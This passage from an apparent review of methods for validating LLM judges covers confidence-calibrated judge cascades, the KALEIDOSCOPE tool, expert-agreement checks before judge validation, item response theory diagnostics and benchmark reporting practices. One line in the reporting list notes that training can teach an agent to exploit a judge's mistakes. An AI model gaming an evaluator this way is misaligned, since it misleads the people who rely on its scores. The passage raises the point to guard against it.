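3. On 500 cases that people have labelled, the researchers find the lowest confidence at which the judge still meets the target, with an allowance for chance.
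4. A cheap judge tries each new case first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge tries, and if none is confident enough, the case remains undecided.

On comparisons of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the judges decided 55.7% of cases. They met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the method's guarantee. GPT-4 never met it when it had to judge every case. On chatbot answers, the judges decided 79.1% of cases and agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of those decisions.

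Having to label cases first limits how much reviewing people save. For a batch of 1,000 summary comparisons, they would have to judge 443 undecided cases on top of the 500 they had already labelled, saving only 57 reviews. With 10,000 comparisons, they would save about half the reviews. For deliverables that take as long to review as GDPval's, the 500 labels alone would take about 900 hours.

When most of the work is bad, a judge that accepts or rejects each piece could meet a target set across all its verdicts by rejecting everything. A company that wants to rely on passes should therefore set the target for passes alone. The guarantee that the judge will meet this target holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones used to calibrate it, so the company would have to recalibrate for a new agent.

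*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) takes a related approach with several judges. For each judge, task and quality, such as the completeness of a summary, it trains a small model to predict whether that judge's score on an item will be close to an expert's. A company could send an item to a person when no judge looks reliable, but it would need expert scores for every kind of task to train these models.

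In some settings a person has to decide every case. Nagl concludes that model judges with rubrics are ready to give students feedback and score benchmarks, but should only assist the examiner when a grade counts. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a score can be such a decision if somebody else relies on it heavily. An examiner who approves a model's grades without checking them may therefore not count as a human reviewer. Nagl wants the examiner to read every script, which improves oversight but loses much of the time saved.

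### Withholding the score

*Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, that withholds automated scores when its model judges don't agree well enough with people. Teams use it to test chatbots, such as one that answers staff questions about procurement. They write a rubric, and people label some of the chatbot's answers. Three model judges then grade the same answers. On each criterion, only judges that match the human labels well enough get a vote on the remaining answers. If none does, the tool gives no overall score for that criterion.

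The judge must match human verdicts with a macro F1 above 0.5. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when humans do. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across all possible verdicts.

This threshold is low. If the human labels split evenly, a judge that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and on a small sample it would meet the threshold about half the time. The judge in the table above would score 0.77 when 8% of the work is good, even though most of the work it approves should have failed. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check and advise teams to set their own according to risk.

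Eight people from four teams tried the tool for three weeks. They generated about 180 test cases and reviewed 40 answers. The tool was set to send 20% of answers to people. Five of the six who returned a questionnaire said the tool made their evaluations more efficient, and all six said they considered the judges' reliability. The study doesn't report how long the reviews took or compare the tool with ordinary manual review. Forty answers across four chatbots are too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

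The reviewers see a model's suggested label before choosing their own. Tan and colleagues make them select a label themselves so that they don't simply approve the model's, but the suggestion could still influence them and make the judges look more accurate than they are.

Still, checking a judge's reliability on each criterion separately seems worthwhile. In the team's experiments on 108 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best judge of both clarity and coherence, but its kappa with human annotators was 0.65 for clarity and only 0.17 for coherence.

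### Testing the experts before the judge

Forum AI, which builds judges from experts' standards, first checks whether the experts can apply those standards consistently. Two experts label the same answers independently, and their agreement must reach an alpha of 0.67 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance) before the company compares the judge with their agreed labels. The company aims for an F1 above 0.70 in that comparison. Goldfarb and colleagues report results for AI answers about the news.

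| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against agreed labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Does a state control the source? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way does a biased answer lean? | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The last question shows why the order matters. A judge with an F1 of 0.79 would have looked ready to use, but the experts' own agreement fell just short of the required threshold, and the company is still revising the instructions. That threshold is less exact than it looks, because the margins of error for 0.65 and 0.69 overlap almost completely.

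The company also compared its source judge with judges that two coding agents had built without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge agreed with experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the others. But its scores for how well a whole answer was sourced correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.37). An editor could use the expert-guided judge to flag doubtful sources, but not to rank whole answers by their sourcing. Building such judges also took several hundred hours of expert interviews across the company's subject areas.

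### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

When a judge's scores differ from people's, it helps to know whether the judge is erratic or applies a different standard. Choi and colleagues separate the two with item response theory, which exam boards use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their model gives the probability that a deliverable will receive a score of at least k:

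probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (quality − b_k)))

Here b_k is the quality at which a deliverable has an even chance of scoring k or more, and a is how sharply scores respond to quality. Each slightly altered version of the judge's instructions has its own a and b values, but a deliverable's quality is the same across versions. If trivial changes in wording alter how scores relate to quality, the judge is inconsistent. If the judge is consistent, the researchers also fit the model to people's scores and compare the two sets of quality estimates.

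None of the seven judges tested was consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o was consistent on three of the four criteria for summaries. On images, every judge was too sensitive to wording, though each gave fairly dependable scores when the wording stayed the same.

On summaries, the judges' estimates of quality rose with people's scores but were on a different scale, which rescaling could partly correct. Such a judge may rank work well even if its pass mark is too high or too low. On images, the judges' estimates sometimes fell as people's scores rose, so the judges were probably assessing something different from what people were. Rescaling can't fix that, so such a judge is unsuitable even for ranking.

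The diagnosis also suggests changes, such as more detailed instructions, which usually made judges less sensitive to wording. When GPT-4o scored how natural a conversation sounded, detailed instructions cut the variation in its scores from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 0.01. Choi and colleagues accept anything below 0.10. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale made the quality estimates more precise. The tests used short texts and images, so nobody knows yet whether these changes work for judges of long deliverables.

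### What a benchmark should publish about its reviewers

Readers can tell which decisions a score supports only if they know how the reviewers reached it. Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a model judge's results state whether they are raw or corrected, and give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with margins of error. Anyone comparing models should give those rates for each model. If the rates are poor or differ a lot between models, the publisher should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.

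For human reviewers and the sample they reviewed, a benchmark should publish:

- how many people reviewed each deliverable, what work they do, and how long they took
- what they could see, including source files, a professional's version or a model's suggested verdict
- how often each person accepted work, and how often they agreed before any discussion
- how many good and bad deliverables the sample contained, and how the organisers chose them
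- whether anyone had used the sample to adjust the judge or train an agent, since training can teach an agent to exploit a judge's mistakes
- whether the reference verdict came from one person, an average or a discussion.

The last item can change the result considerably. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had 0.96. Matching one professor is therefore a much easier test for a judge than matching the average. Nagl finds that studies of legal grading use different references and rarely report how well the human graders agreed.

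Benchmark organisers should also release the work that was reviewed, along with the verdicts, where confidentiality allows. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on executives' decisions, relies on human experts and warns that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisers lose access to the people who took part. A different panel would give somewhat different scores, so a fair comparison could mean repeating the whole study. With the original files and verdicts, other researchers could at least test a new judge without hiring anyone.
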